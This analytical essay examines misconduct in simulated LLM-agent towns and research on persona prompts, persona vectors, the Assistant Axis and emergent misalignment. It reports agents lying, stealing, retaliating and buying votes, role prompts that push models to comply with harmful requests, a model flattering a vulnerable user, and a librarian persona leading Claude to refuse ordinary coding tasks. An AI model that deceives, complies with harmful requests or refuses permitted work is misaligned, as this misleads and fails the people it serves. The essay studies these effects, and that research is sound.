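The timing of the flags may matter more than the total. The screening model flagged nothing in the Claude town for the first nine days. The first two flags came on the tenth day, and there were 29 by the end. A week-long test would have recorded no violence or deception. The daily totals don't separate the pleas of poverty from the experiments, so it is unclear which came first.

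It is doubtful whether the agents broke a rule by lying. Akkil and colleagues list deception among the acts that the towns explicitly prohibited, but they also define the category of misconduct that includes deception as acts that break no explicit rule. Neither the original five articles of the constitution nor the printed prompt forbids lying. The closest requirement is that claims of discovery or progress be supported with evidence. By contrast, punching and stealing are called criminal wherever they are mentioned. One reading of the Claude town is therefore that its agents followed the written rules closely and were less careful where no written rule applied.

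The audit also looked for bribes and bought votes. The Grok agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes, but across all five towns only two vote trades and no bribes went through. In one of those trades, in the mixed town, the recipient returned the payment.

The totals are probably too low. The screening model received actions in batches of 50, with only the first 300 characters of each action's details, so it would have missed most lies by omission. It was also a Gemini model, so it may have flagged too few actions in the Gemini town.

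### The "shared hallucination" of the Gemini town

Akkil and colleagues gave each town a label. They called the Gemini town "shared hallucination with sustained conflict", and the shorter "shared hallucination" became popular with journalists. The full label applies to a town where the population survives, agents communicate frequently, violations accumulate throughout, and the agents maintain elaborate stories with no basis in the simulation's records.

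The researchers assigned the labels by their own judgment and report no check of whether other readers would agree. They wrote five descriptions for five towns, and each town received a different one. Two of the towns have labels that do not fit them. "Collapse" means that fewer than half the agents are left before the end, which describes the Grok, GPT-5-mini and mixed towns. But the GPT-5-mini town is classed as "dysfunction without governance", which requires an intact population, although all its agents were dead within a week. The mixed town is placed in a category for cases that fit no other label, although it meets the definition of collapse.

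Any town where crime continues will meet one of the criteria for the Gemini label, because a running total of violations can never fall. The important criterion concerns groundless stories, which the paper does not count. The audit provides only indirect evidence. Half of the 16 flagged statements in the Gemini town were impossible to check, including boasts such as "I rewrote the ledger". No tool allowed an agent to rewrite the ledger, so the boast was empty, but it came from one agent and does not show that ten agents shared a belief.

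To show a shared hallucination, someone would have to trace a false claim from its first speaker into other agents' memories and check whether they acted on it. A better candidate comes from the mixed town, where the agents voted to create a new resident called Lux. The Town Hall Administrator, a language model that manages proposals for the platform, marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing for Lux's arrival, and Kade and another agent published a letter of welcome.

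The agents seem to have got this false belief from the town's official record, so they had good reason to hold it. The audit still lists a claim about Lux among its confirmed cases of misinformation, because the records contain no agent by that name. If the speaker made the claim after the proposal's status changed, it was repeating information that every agent had received from the town hall.

In its post, the company also suggests that creative agents may be predisposed to instability, because the Gemini town was both the most inventive and the most violent. One town is too little evidence for that general claim. The mixed town published more posts than the Gemini town (360 against 281) but had about half as many crimes, and the Claude town published nearly as many (249) and had no crimes.

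### Normative drift

The mixed town was meant to show whether a model behaves differently among other models. Akkil and colleagues call the effect normative drift, a change in an agent's conduct towards the norms practised by the agents around it. They compared the share of each model's actions that were violations in its own town and in the mixed one:

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
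|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Two of these changes are tiny. GPT-5-mini's agents committed five violations in about 1,000 actions, so its increase amounts to one extra violation. Claude's increase comes from three violations by a single agent.

Grok's tenfold drop is large enough to need an explanation. Akkil and colleagues attribute it to the influence of a peaceful majority. That description of the town is fair, because Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 recorded violations and the other eight agents only 21. (Elsewhere in the paper, the same town exposes the Claude agents to a "high-violation majority".)

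Another possible explanation is which characters each model played. In the mixed town, Grok played Genome, Anvil and Blackbox, while Gemini played Anchor, Flora and Mira. Grok's average in its own town therefore included all four of the most provocative cards, while its average in the mixed town included only Blackbox's. A fair comparison would use the same three characters in both towns. Retaliation could also account for part of the drop, since an agent that nobody punches cannot punch back. In that case, its neighbors would affect its behavior without teaching it any norm.

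### Kade's three violations

Kade is the Claude agent behind the drift figures. In the all-Claude town, Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions. In the mixed town, Flora began burning buildings on the fourth day, and by the tenth had burned Kade's home and the library twice each. Kade then threatened Flora, saying "You burned my home twice", and stole from Flora twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions.

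In its post, the company says that Claude-based agents adopted coercive tactics and presents this as a sign that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. Only one of the two Claude agents used such tactics. The other, Lovely, committed no violations and built a monument to the agents who had died.

Retaliation explains Kade's behavior better than learning does. An agent that had absorbed the norms of its violent neighbors would probably have robbed bystanders too, or set a fire. Kade watched dozens of fires but lit none, and all three of its violations targeted the agent that had burned its home. Nobody in the Claude town burned anything, so Kade never faced such an attack there and could have had the same disposition to retaliate.

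Chance is also hard to rule out. The three acts belong to one episode. If Kade had such an episode once every 4,122 actions on average, it would still go 1,826 actions without one about 64 per cent of the time.

Research on conformity distinguishes several things "drift" might mean. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) separates going along with a group to fit in from treating its opinions as information about the right answer. Neither describes an agent that strikes back at an arsonist. *Reading the Room* (2026) found that a model joining an established community often copied habits unrelated to membership, even when the copying was penalized. An agent could pick up violence in the same superficial way, without treating it as a norm. However, that experiment placed one newcomer in a settled community, whereas all the agents in Emergence World arrived on the same day.

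By contrast, confirmed deception by Claude agents fell from 18 cases in their own town to none in the mixed town, where all four of their flagged statements were truthful offers of credits for votes. If Kade's three violations count as moral decline under bad influence, this should count as improvement, but two agents are too few to establish either. The paper attributes 10 of the mixed town's 12 confirmed cases to Gemini agents and three to Grok agents, which adds up to 13.

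### Counts that disagree

Readers will find several different crime totals for the same towns. Most of the differences come from what was counted:

| Town | Successful crimes | Everything the screening model flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 29 |
| Grok | 183 | 414 |
| Gemini | 683 | 1,018 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 23 |
| Mixed | 352 | 600 |

The screening model judged all 70,489 logged actions. It flagged failed attempts, threats, deception, and an agent's memory note about a past theft. It flagged no deception in the GPT-5-mini town, so at least 21 of that town's 23 flags must have been threats, failed attempts, mentions or mistakes. The first column is the better measure of crime.

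Press reports mostly use that column. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, gives 183 crimes for Grok and 683 for Gemini. Moneywise gives 204 for Grok, which appears in neither the paper nor the company's post. It may come from another run, since totals varied between runs.

The mixed town's crime counts are harder to reconcile. The company's post reports 352 crimes, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The breakdown should be larger, because it includes at least one threat (Kade's), which the post's count leaves out. The breakdown also lists 28 fires for Flora, while the account of Kade's case lists 56, exactly double, which suggests that someone counted each fire twice. However, the larger number is plausible too, because Kade complained on the tenth day that Flora had already burned 27 buildings, and Flora set 12 more fires on the twelfth,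 though Kade may have blamed Flora for some of Mira's fires.

These gaps affect the evidence for normative drift, because the rates for the mixed town use the lower count. Gemini agents committed 219 of the 237 violations, so most of the missing 115 were probably theirs. Adding all 115 to Gemini's count would raise its rate in the mixed town from 4.2 to about 6.4 per cent, above the 5.3 per cent in its own town. The mixed town would then appear to raise Gemini's violation rate rather than lower it.

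### One reported run per town

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and say that its general character stayed the same, but they publish figures for only one run of each. A reader can be fairly confident that the Grok town was violent and the Claude town was not. Nobody can tell from one run whether the mixed town's 352 crimes were typical, or whether Kade would retaliate in another. The ten agents in a town also aren't ten independent observations, since one early punch can draw several of them into a feud.

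The researchers chose inexpensive models because running ten agents continuously for 15 days is costly. They describe the four models as matched in cost and warn against treating the results as a ranking of companies. The match is loose, because Sonnet was Anthropic's middle-sized model, above the smaller Haiku, while Grok 4.1 Fast (run with its reasoning switched off), Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini were their makers' light versions. Sonnet's greater capability, rather than better behavior, could explain some of the Claude town's order, and especially its agents' success at remembering to recharge. At least one of the towns can no longer be repeated exactly, because the Grok model has been retired.

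## What a persona prompt changes inside the model

In Emergence World, Grok and Claude each played a character called Anchor from the same card. Anchor threw punches when Grok played the character and proposed a law about testable research when Claude did. Researchers can't tell from logs of behavior what the card changed in either model. They have studied that question by developing a general account of role-play and by measuring the numbers a model computes while it plays a character.

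### Many characters in one model

In pre-training, a model learns to predict text. Post-training then turns the resulting base model into an assistant. Pre-training text is full of real and fictional people, so to predict it well, the model has to predict how a jealous colleague or a patient nurse would speak.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains the effect of a persona prompt in terms of text continuation. If a text opens with a description of a character, the most plausible continuation is what someone who fits the description would say. The model fills in whatever the description leaves out by drawing on the novels, screenplays and interviews in its training text.

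At any point, many characters are consistent with the text so far, and each new line narrows the range. The model does not settle on one of them, whereas an actor studies a single part in advance. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A model told to think of an object answers yes or no until the player gives up, then names an object that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that last reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well, so it had never chosen one. In the same way, Nora's card could produce a shopkeeper who spreads rumors in one run and one who sulks in the next.

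Regenerating replies also helps to identify why a statement is false. If the details change each time, the model is making them up. If the same false detail keeps returning, the model may have learned it in training, or it may be playing a liar. Changing the listener can help to tell these apart, because a competent liar adapts to the listener. A dishonest car dealer would lie about a car's age only to a buyer who doesn't know it, so asking the same question while posing as a better-informed buyer can expose the lie. A simulated town is well suited to regenerating replies, because the program can restore the moment before Isabella mentioned Sam's announcement and let her speak again.

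Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models and left open how far their account holds after post-training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that it largely does. In their view, the helpful assistant is one more character, which post-training selects and refines. In the formal version of this view, pre-training gives the model a probability distribution over characters, post-training updates it, and the text of a conversation updates it again.

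An invented example shows how this could give Nora a trait that her card never mentions. Suppose 80 per cent of the shopkeepers in the training text are kindly and 20 per cent are vindictive, and that writers describe 5 per cent of the kindly ones and 60 per cent of the vindictive ones as slow to forgive. By Bayes' rule:

*P(vindictive | slow to forgive) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.75*

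If a vindictive shopkeeper would lie about a rival 40 per cent of the time and a kindly one 2 per cent, the chance of a lie rises from 9.6 to 30.5 per cent. Once Nora has told one lie and the program has stored it, the probability that she is vindictive rises to 98 per cent, and the chance of another lie rises to 39 per cent. The account predicts that an agent's own misconduct can make further misconduct more likely, but only up to the rate for the worst character that fits.

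Something similar may have happened to the Grok account on X in July 2025. According to Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, its instructions had come to include "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Over 16 hours, the account went from sometimes praising Hitler to calling itself MechaHitler. None of the instructions quoted in the article mentions Hitler. The account also had a live feed of posts on X, where its worst remarks drew the most attention. The Grok chatbot on the company's website had no such feed and did not change. But it may never have received the instructions either, because the company blamed them on an update to the X account's own software. Comparing the two therefore can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the feed.

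### What would count against this account

If the account is right, traits that a prompt never mentions should appear roughly as often as they accompany the named traits in ordinary text. Persona prompts that changed only the traits they named, or that produced combinations of traits no real or fictional character has, would be evidence against it. The lower mathematics scores of ChatGPT's physically disabled persona fit the prediction, and so does Yuriko's belief that her neighbor Adam Smith wrote *Wealth of Nations*.

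Marks and colleagues rely mainly on evidence from training. A model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were in the nineteenth century, and gave the number of US states as 38. Models trained to write insecure code expressed a wish to harm people. This effect disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because writing it on request is not evidence of bad character.

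In the forum discussion of *the persona selection model*, one reader objected that the account could have explained the opposite results equally well. Careless programmers write most of the world's insecure code, so one might have expected a model trained on it to become careless rather than evil. The reader asked for predictions made in advance. A proponent of the account replied that the code in the experiment looked deliberately harmful, which the reader disputed. The bird names are better evidence, as the reader partly conceded, because it is hard to see how the account could have predicted that the model would stay in the present.

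The account is also hard to refute because it allows exceptions. Marks and colleagues attribute mistakes no person would make, such as ranking 9.11 above 9.9, to the limited ability of the model playing the character. That is plausible, but the same explanation could account for almost any strange behavior.

Zhou and colleagues measured how personas shifted the answers of seven open models before and after post-training. The shifts generally kept their direction, which offers some independent support for the idea that post-training works with characters the model already has. Their average size after post-training was between 0.76 and 4.96 times the size before, so training a model as an assistant can make it much more responsive to a persona. In one model, post-training strengthened the effects of most persona attributes but weakened those of gender.

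Post-training does add something new, however. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a probability problem and a plan to poison a city's water. The model wrote "heads", which meant the harmless task, 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time. The base model usually gave both outcomes about equal probability in such tests. Since the model was writing the user's words, Marks and colleagues suggest that the assistant's traits may influence everything the model writes. This could help explain Smallville's courteous residents and the villains who could not scheme, but nobody has tested this in either case.

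### Finding a trait in a model's activations

A model computes its output in a series of layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Chen, Arditi and colleagues described a way to find personality traits in these numbers in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied it as follows:

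1. Write two opposed instructions, for instance to be evil and not to be evil.
2. Ask the model the same questions under both. One of theirs was what to do with a neighbor's lost wallet full of cash.
3. Record the activations at one layer and average them over all the tokens of each response.
4. Average the results for each instruction and subtract one from the other.

The difference is the persona vector:

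*v = (average h with the trait) − (average h without it)*

Here *h* stands for the averaged activations of one response. To see how strongly a new response expresses the trait, a researcher can compute its projection, which is its position along the direction of *v*:

*projection = (h · v) / |v|*

The dot stands for multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products, and |*v*| is the length of the vector. A researcher can also change the model's behavior by adding a multiple of the vector to its activations while it writes, a technique called steering:

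*new h = h + αv*

Suppose a layer had only two numbers instead of thousands. Vindictive responses average (6, 3) and forgiving ones (3, −1), so *v* = (3, 4), which has length 5.

| Response | Activations | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Average vindictive response | (6, 3) | 6.0 |
| Average forgiving response | (3, −1) | 1.0 |
| Nora's remark about the bakery | (4, 1) | 3.2 |
| The same remark with *α* = 0.5 | (5.5, 3) | 5.7 |

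Nora's remark is a little less than halfway from forgiving to vindictive, and steering moves it almost all the way. A response at (8, −2) would also have a projection of 3.2, although its activations are quite different. The projection measures only the position along *v*, so it leaves out most of what the response is about.

Steering is better evidence than projection that a vector affects the model's behavior. A projection might rise only because spiteful people tend to use short sentences, but adding a vector that captured only sentence length wouldn't make the model spiteful.

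### Evil, sycophancy and hallucination

*Persona Vectors* covered a handful of traits, including evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and a tendency to hallucinate. As Marks and colleagues summarize the results, adding each vector produced the corresponding behavior. Training data, system prompts and examples in a conversation could all strengthen or weaken the same vectors. Persona vectors are relevant to character cards because prompts and training appear to act on the same part of the model.

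The vector for evil broke down into smaller components, including psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. A prompt that moves a model in this direction might therefore make an agent both abusive and manipulative. Hallucination had its own vector, so an agent could start inventing facts without becoming more hostile.

Zeng and colleagues extended the method to 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They steered each model at increasing strengths, and a judge model scored from 0 to 100 how strongly the responses expressed each trait. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and hardly rose with it. They called it steerable if it started lower and rose by at least 10 points. They called the rest intractable, including traits for which the method could not produce a vector.

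Both models naturally showed all nine traits of a working agent, including "resourceful", "ethical" and "opportunistic". Steering had its largest effects on traits they normally lack, namely hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy. If persona prompts work the same way, a character card can increase an agent's exaggeration and fabrication more than its conscientiousness. That would fit the exaggerated partisans on X, but Zeng and colleagues steered the models directly and did not test character cards.

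The models differed most on 19 general traits such as sarcasm, anger and optimism, of which 16 were steerable in Qwen and only 7 in gpt-oss. The method failed for evil in gpt-oss because the model refused to write the examples when its prompt contained the word "evil". But a vector taken from a further-trained version of gpt-oss worked in the original, and the remaining refusals appeared in the model's written reasoning. Post-training had apparently stopped the model from expressing the trait when prompted, but had not removed it.

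Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen with all 171 pairs of general traits. Two steerable traits sometimes weakened each other, but this never happened when one of the pair was natural. A card that makes Nora proud, quick-witted and slow to forgive may therefore have an effect that can't be predicted by testing each trait separately.

### The Assistant Axis

A persona vector describes one trait. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the largest differences between whole characters. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from consultant and teacher to ghost and demon. Each model answered 240 questions under each of five prompts for a role, giving 1,200 responses per role. The researchers kept the responses that a judge model considered in character and averaged the activations from them to give each role a position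 in the model's activation space.

They then used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. In all three models, the direction with the most variation ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles like reviewer and consultant. The default assistant was close to the end with the consultants. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis more simply, as a difference of averages:

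*axis = (average h as the default assistant) − (average h in other roles)*

The two directions were similar. Much of the axis seems to exist before post-training, since moving a base model towards the assistant end made it more likely to describe itself as a therapist or consultant. This supports the idea that companies select and refine an existing kind of character rather than create a new one.

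Steering a model away from the assistant persona made it stop identifying as an AI. When asked where it came from, Qwen in the role of an economist normally answered that a Chinese company had developed it, but with steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. In the role of a debugger, the steered model claimed to be Alex Carter, a programmer with over a decade of experience. An invented birthplace is harmless in a simulated town, where the agent is supposed to be a person, but it shows that the same internal change that makes a model commit to a role can make it give false details about itself.

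### Conversations that move a model away from its default

Lu and colleagues also let the three models talk to simulated users for up to 15 turns, without any persona prompt. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed near their default character while helping with code or writing, but moved far from it when a user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness.

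The user's latest message predicted the model's position on the axis fairly well, accounting for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation, but it was a poor predictor of how much that position had changed since the previous reply. The model therefore seems to respond quickly to the latest message more than it drifts gradually, although each message also depends on the conversation before it.

A conversation can move the model toward the assistant persona or away from it. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker who helps clients trade on inside information. Questions about the broker's background moved it away from the assistant, while requests for ordinary explanations brought it back. After enough requests for explanations, it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns, although it had consistently answered earlier unethical requests. By analogy, an agent may slip out of character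 if it spends the day explaining things and stay in character if it talks about its past and feelings.

A model is more likely, but not certain, to comply with harmful requests when a role moves it far from its default assistant persona. Lu and colleagues gave a model a role, asked an unrelated question, and then made a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the default assistant, the more often the model complied. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounts for about 15 to 27 per cent of the variation in compliance. The content of the role also matters, as it did for the personality prompts that made models less toxic. Playing an angel and playing a demon moved the model about equally far, but it complied more often as the demon.

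Some of the worst replies in the conversations without a persona were affectionate. Llama told a lonely user "I've never interacted with anyone like you before", and later endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. A toxicity classifier would probably not flag the first remark, although it is false flattery of a vulnerable person.

### Limiting the movement

To stop a model from moving too far, Lu and colleagues set a minimum for its position on the axis, which they call activation capping. With *v* now standing for the axis, scaled to length 1, and *τ* for the minimum, the rule is:

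*new h = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)*

If *τ* is 2 and a response has a projection of 0.5, the bracket gives −1.5, and subtracting −1.5*v* raises the projection to 2. A response with a projection of 3 is unchanged. The researchers set the minimum, *τ*, near the default assistant's average position and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

They tested capping with prompts that assign a character likely to comply with harmful requests. Without capping, such prompts produced harmful replies 65 to 89 per cent of the time across the three models, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent when the models received only the request. Capping, tested on Qwen and Llama, cut the number of harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent with no loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers tried many settings and appear to have chosen the best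 one on these same tests, so the result probably somewhat overstates how well capping works.

None of the four ability tests measured how well a model plays a character. The capped Qwen still accepted the role of the broker but steered its clients towards legal alternatives, which is safer but a poor portrayal of a corrupt broker. Capping every agent in a town would probably reduce abuse, but the agents might then all behave like assistants and differ only in name and job.

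### How one bad trait can bring others

Training experiments provide the most detailed evidence that one kind of misconduct can spread to others. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in a single field, such as health or law. They then asked it 44 unrelated questions and counted replies that showed malice or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A model trained only on bad car-maintenance advice advised a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general misconduct *emergent misalignment*.

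To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into components, few of which are active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million components. They picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training and steered the model with each one to see which affected its behavior.

The component with the strongest effect was named the "toxic persona" because it was most active on lines spoken by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model talk like a comically evil villain, and subtracting it from the badly trained models reduced their misconduct. Training those models on a few hundred correct examples also restored good behavior, even when the examples came from a different field. This recovery is easier to explain if the bad training selected an existing character than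 if it taught the model many separate kinds of wrongdoing.

The toxic persona made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not increase factual errors, which rose instead with a component for sarcasm and satire. As with the persona vectors, hostility and false statements seem to have partly separate causes, so an agent that starts to threaten its neighbors will not necessarily become less accurate.

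All these experiments changed the model through training, which lasts, whereas a character card affects only the text that follows it. But Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona component was also strongly active when users tried to get around safety rules by telling the model to adopt a character. People write those prompts to produce a character without scruples, though. A more ordinary character, such as a proud shopkeeper, might activate the component weakly or not at all, and the paper does not test such characters.

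### Fading attention to the prompt

The changes described so far happen as soon as a model processes its prompt. Persona drift happens later, and the best-known explanation is that the model's attention to the prompt weakens as the conversation grows.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of the same chatbot talk for eight rounds, each with its own instruction, such as to answer in French or to sound joyful. At each round, the researchers replaced the partner's message with a test question, and a short program checked whether the reply still followed the instruction. In 200 conversations between copies of Llama 2 70B, the chatbots gradually stopped following their own instructions. They also began to follow their partner's instruction, although they had access only to the messages it had produced.

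Attention is the mechanism by which a model decides how much each earlier token counts when it produces the next one. Every attention head, one of many units that do this in parallel, distributes a total weight of 1 over all the tokens so far. The share that goes to the prompt is:

*π = sum of the weights on the prompt's tokens*

In the attention head that Li and colleagues plotted, the weight on the prompt stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. If the head had weighted all tokens equally, the weight would have fallen gradually as the text grew. A persona prompt of 200 tokens would have received 20 per cent of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens and 5 per cent in a text of 4,000. Li and colleagues suggest that the other speaker's text causes the sharp drop, because it differs from what the model would have written.

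This doesn't prove that fading attention causes the drift. Li and colleagues measured attention in a much smaller Llama model than the one in which they measured drift, and they say they had shown only that the two occur together. They also artificially increased the weight on the prompt, which kept the chatbots closer to their instructions with less loss of general performance than two other methods caused. This result is consistent with fading attention being the cause, but a stronger prompt could also counteract drift that had another cause.

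Later work has confirmed the drift more clearly than its proposed cause, fading attention. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites a 2026 experiment in which several types of model followed instructions less well as conversations grew longer. It still treats fading attention as a hypothesis, and adds that models trained to please may drift towards whatever seems socially desirable. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports that agents could revert to the default assistant when the persona was no longer in the system prompt but remained in the conversation, so having the description somewhere in the text was evidently not enough to make the model speak as that character.

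### Drift usually makes agents milder

A hostile character that drifts back towards the default assistant should become more polite. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found such drift in long dialogues. Their characters refused more unsafe requests, and their answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from the assigned role and towards those of the same model without a persona. The movement was clearest when the user wanted help with a task. The prison study is consistent with this drift, since abuse there mostly stayed level or declined after an early peak.

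Fading attention therefore can't explain why violations in the Gemini town became more frequent over time, unless the model's default behavior was worse than the behavior its cards described. Fading may also matter less in a town than in a chat, because the basic loop described at the start sends Nora's card again on every turn, whereas a chatbot's instructions fall further behind as the conversation grows. Long lists of memories could still draw attention away from the card, but nobody has published a measurement of this.

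Drift towards the partner is different because its direction depends on which agents an agent talks to. Li and colleagues' chatbots adopted the instruction given to their partner, much as Isabella in Smallville took up her neighbors' interests. An agent surrounded by hostile characters could therefore become more hostile, even as the effect of its own hostile persona card faded. Groups may also make characters less stable. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* describes an earlier experiment in which telling several agents to debate made them abandon their personas more often, even though debating should have kept their views apart.

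Lu and colleagues' models drifted away from the default assistant, while the characters in the long dialogues drifted towards it. Agents in a town are more like those characters because they usually begin with a persona, but an emotional conversation might delay their drift towards the default.

### From single models to simulated societies

Researchers have measured drift in conversations between two models, so this part of the explanation requires the least extrapolation to a society of agents. The evidence about traits and the Assistant Axis requires more, because it comes from studying one model at a time, mostly as it answered questions or responded to simulated users.

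Flora's card plausibly moved Gemini away from its default character and towards something like the toxic persona. The published accounts of Emergence World, Smallville and the prison study include no activation measurements that could confirm this. Only the companies that own Grok, Gemini, Claude and GPT-5-mini could take such measurements, because outsiders have no access to the models' internals.

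A town run on open models would let researchers record the projection of every message on the vectors for evil and hallucination. They could compare the same agent with its own card and with a neutral card, and just before and after a neighbor insults it. A projection that was high from the first turn would suggest that the card was responsible. If it rose only after an insult, the neighbor would more likely be the cause. The rise might come within a single turn, since the models in Lu and colleagues' conversations followed the latest message closely.

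Such a test would have to use each town's own model, since persona effects carry over poorly from one model to another. Lu and colleagues studied non-reasoning models of up to 70 billion parameters, and they note that none was a frontier model.

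## Persona, model or surroundings: experiments that separate the causes

Most researchers cannot measure the activations of the models behind published simulations, but they can separate the causes of an agent's behavior by changing its persona and its model independently. Emergence World ran the same ten persona cards on different models but did not test other cards.

### Crossing personas with models

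In a crossed design, every persona runs on every model while everything else stays the same. Suppose researchers write a mild card and a vindictive card for Nora, run both on two invented models, and record the percentage of her messages that are toxic:

| | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild Nora | 2 | 12 | 7 |
| Vindictive Nora | 8 | 18 | 13 |
| Average | 5 | 15 | 10 |

The vindictive card adds six points on either model, and model B adds ten points with either card. To divide the variation, the researchers square each distance from the overall average of 10 and add up the squares over the four cells:

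- Persona: both averages are 3 points from 10, which gives 4 × 3² = 36.
- Model: both averages are 5 points from 10, which gives 4 × 5² = 100.
- Total: the cells themselves give 64 + 4 + 4 + 64 = 136.

The persona's share is 36/136, or 26 per cent, and the model's is 74 per cent. The division is less informative when the persona matters on only one model:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild Nora | 2 | 2 |
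| Vindictive Nora | 2 | 34 |

Here the persona and the model each account for a third of the variation, and the remaining third is their interaction, the part that depends on which persona is paired with which model. The persona card has no effect on model A and accounts for the whole difference on model B, so saying that the persona explains a third of the variation would mislead a user of either model.

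The shares also depend on what the researchers chose to compare. If they had compared two mild persona cards, the persona's share would have been close to zero. An experiment also needs several runs per cell to distinguish an interaction from chance.

### A librarian asked to write code

Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026), in *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, ran a full crossed design with four persona conditions, 12 programming tasks, two models and five runs of each combination. The personas were short biographies of two engineers and of Linnea, a research librarian. Linnea's biography did not mention programming. These are the shares of automatic tests that the models' code passed:

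| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 92.2% | 96.8% |
| Librarian | 67.1% | 94.5% |

By the method above, the persona accounts for about 33 per cent of the variation among these four averages, the model for 45 and the interaction between them for 23. The pattern is clearer in the table, where the librarian persona lowered Claude's average by 25 points and GPT-5.5's by only 2.

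Claude added a disclaimer such as "I'm a research librarian, not a software developer" to 55 of its 60 replies, and 12 replies contained no code. GPT-5.5 wrote no disclaimers and never declined. Salomon and colleagues planned the comparison between models in advance but noticed the disclaimers only afterwards.

Both models gave shorter answers when playing one of the engineers, whose biography mentioned that his code tends to run short. Claude's answers shrank by 30 per cent and GPT-5.5's by 25 per cent. The models therefore differed more in what they inferred from the card than in whether they used what it stated. Claude's refusals fitted the persona but were unhelpful, so whether they count as a failure depends on what the persona was for.

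### Split or steal

*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) tested personas in a game that rewards betrayal. Two players talk, then each secretly chooses to split or steal. Each gets 3 points if both split and 1 if both steal. If only one steals, that player gets 5 and the other gets none. Twenty Portuguese characters, including a vengeful one and a selfish one, played 15 rounds on each of four small open models at two randomness settings. Their opponent was always GPT-4.1 mini with the same prompt.

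Both players split in about 74 per cent of the 2,400 rounds. One player exploited the other in fewer than 11 per cent, so both must have stolen in at least 15 per cent. Phi4 and Ministral split in every round of most sessions, whichever character they were playing, while the two Gemma models varied more. As in the second invented table, it seems that a hostile persona card could change the behaviour of only some of the models.

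The differences between groups of characters are less certain. Characters with trusting or dutiful personalities cooperated most reliably, and the "analytical" group was the most likely to exploit the opponent. But that group had only two members, a detached woman and a man who loves risk. Exploitation also requires an opponent who splits, so a selfish character who provoked the opponent into stealing would have had fewer chances to do it. Each character played only one session per model and setting, which is too few to identify the combinations that matter.

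### Who gets the comments

On Moltbook, most agents' models and personas are unknown. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, therefore placed Moltbook personas in simulated networks that they built themselves. Each persona consisted of a name, a biography and up to five past posts. In each run, they divided the personas equally among two, three or four open models, and they rotated the models across runs so that the same persona ran on different models. The 214 networks had 20 to 40 agents and ran for 100 steps.

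The experiment measured how many comments an agent received per post. To keep a model from attracting comments simply by posting more, the program temporarily stopped that model's agents from starting new threads when they exceeded their fair share of posts by more than five percentage points.

Agents running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b attracted the most comments in 94 per cent of the two- and three-model networks that included it. The same persona received an average of 11.5 comments per post with gpt-oss and 8.9 with Magistral, a Mistral model. These are the shares of variation in comments per post:

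| Models in the network | Persona | Agent's own model | Own model and the other models present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 8.6% | 10.2% | 27.8% |
| Three | 7.0% | 15.6% | 26.7% |
| Four | 5.6% | 31.7% | 31.7% |

Roytburg and Ippolito conclude that an agent's model matters more as a network includes more models. The last column supports a more modest conclusion, because the combined share of all the models hardly changes. In networks with fewer models, an agent's comments depended partly on which other models were present, and those models varied between runs. The four-model runs in the table all used the same four models, including both gpt-oss and Magistral, so the analysis assigned the entire share to the agent's own model.

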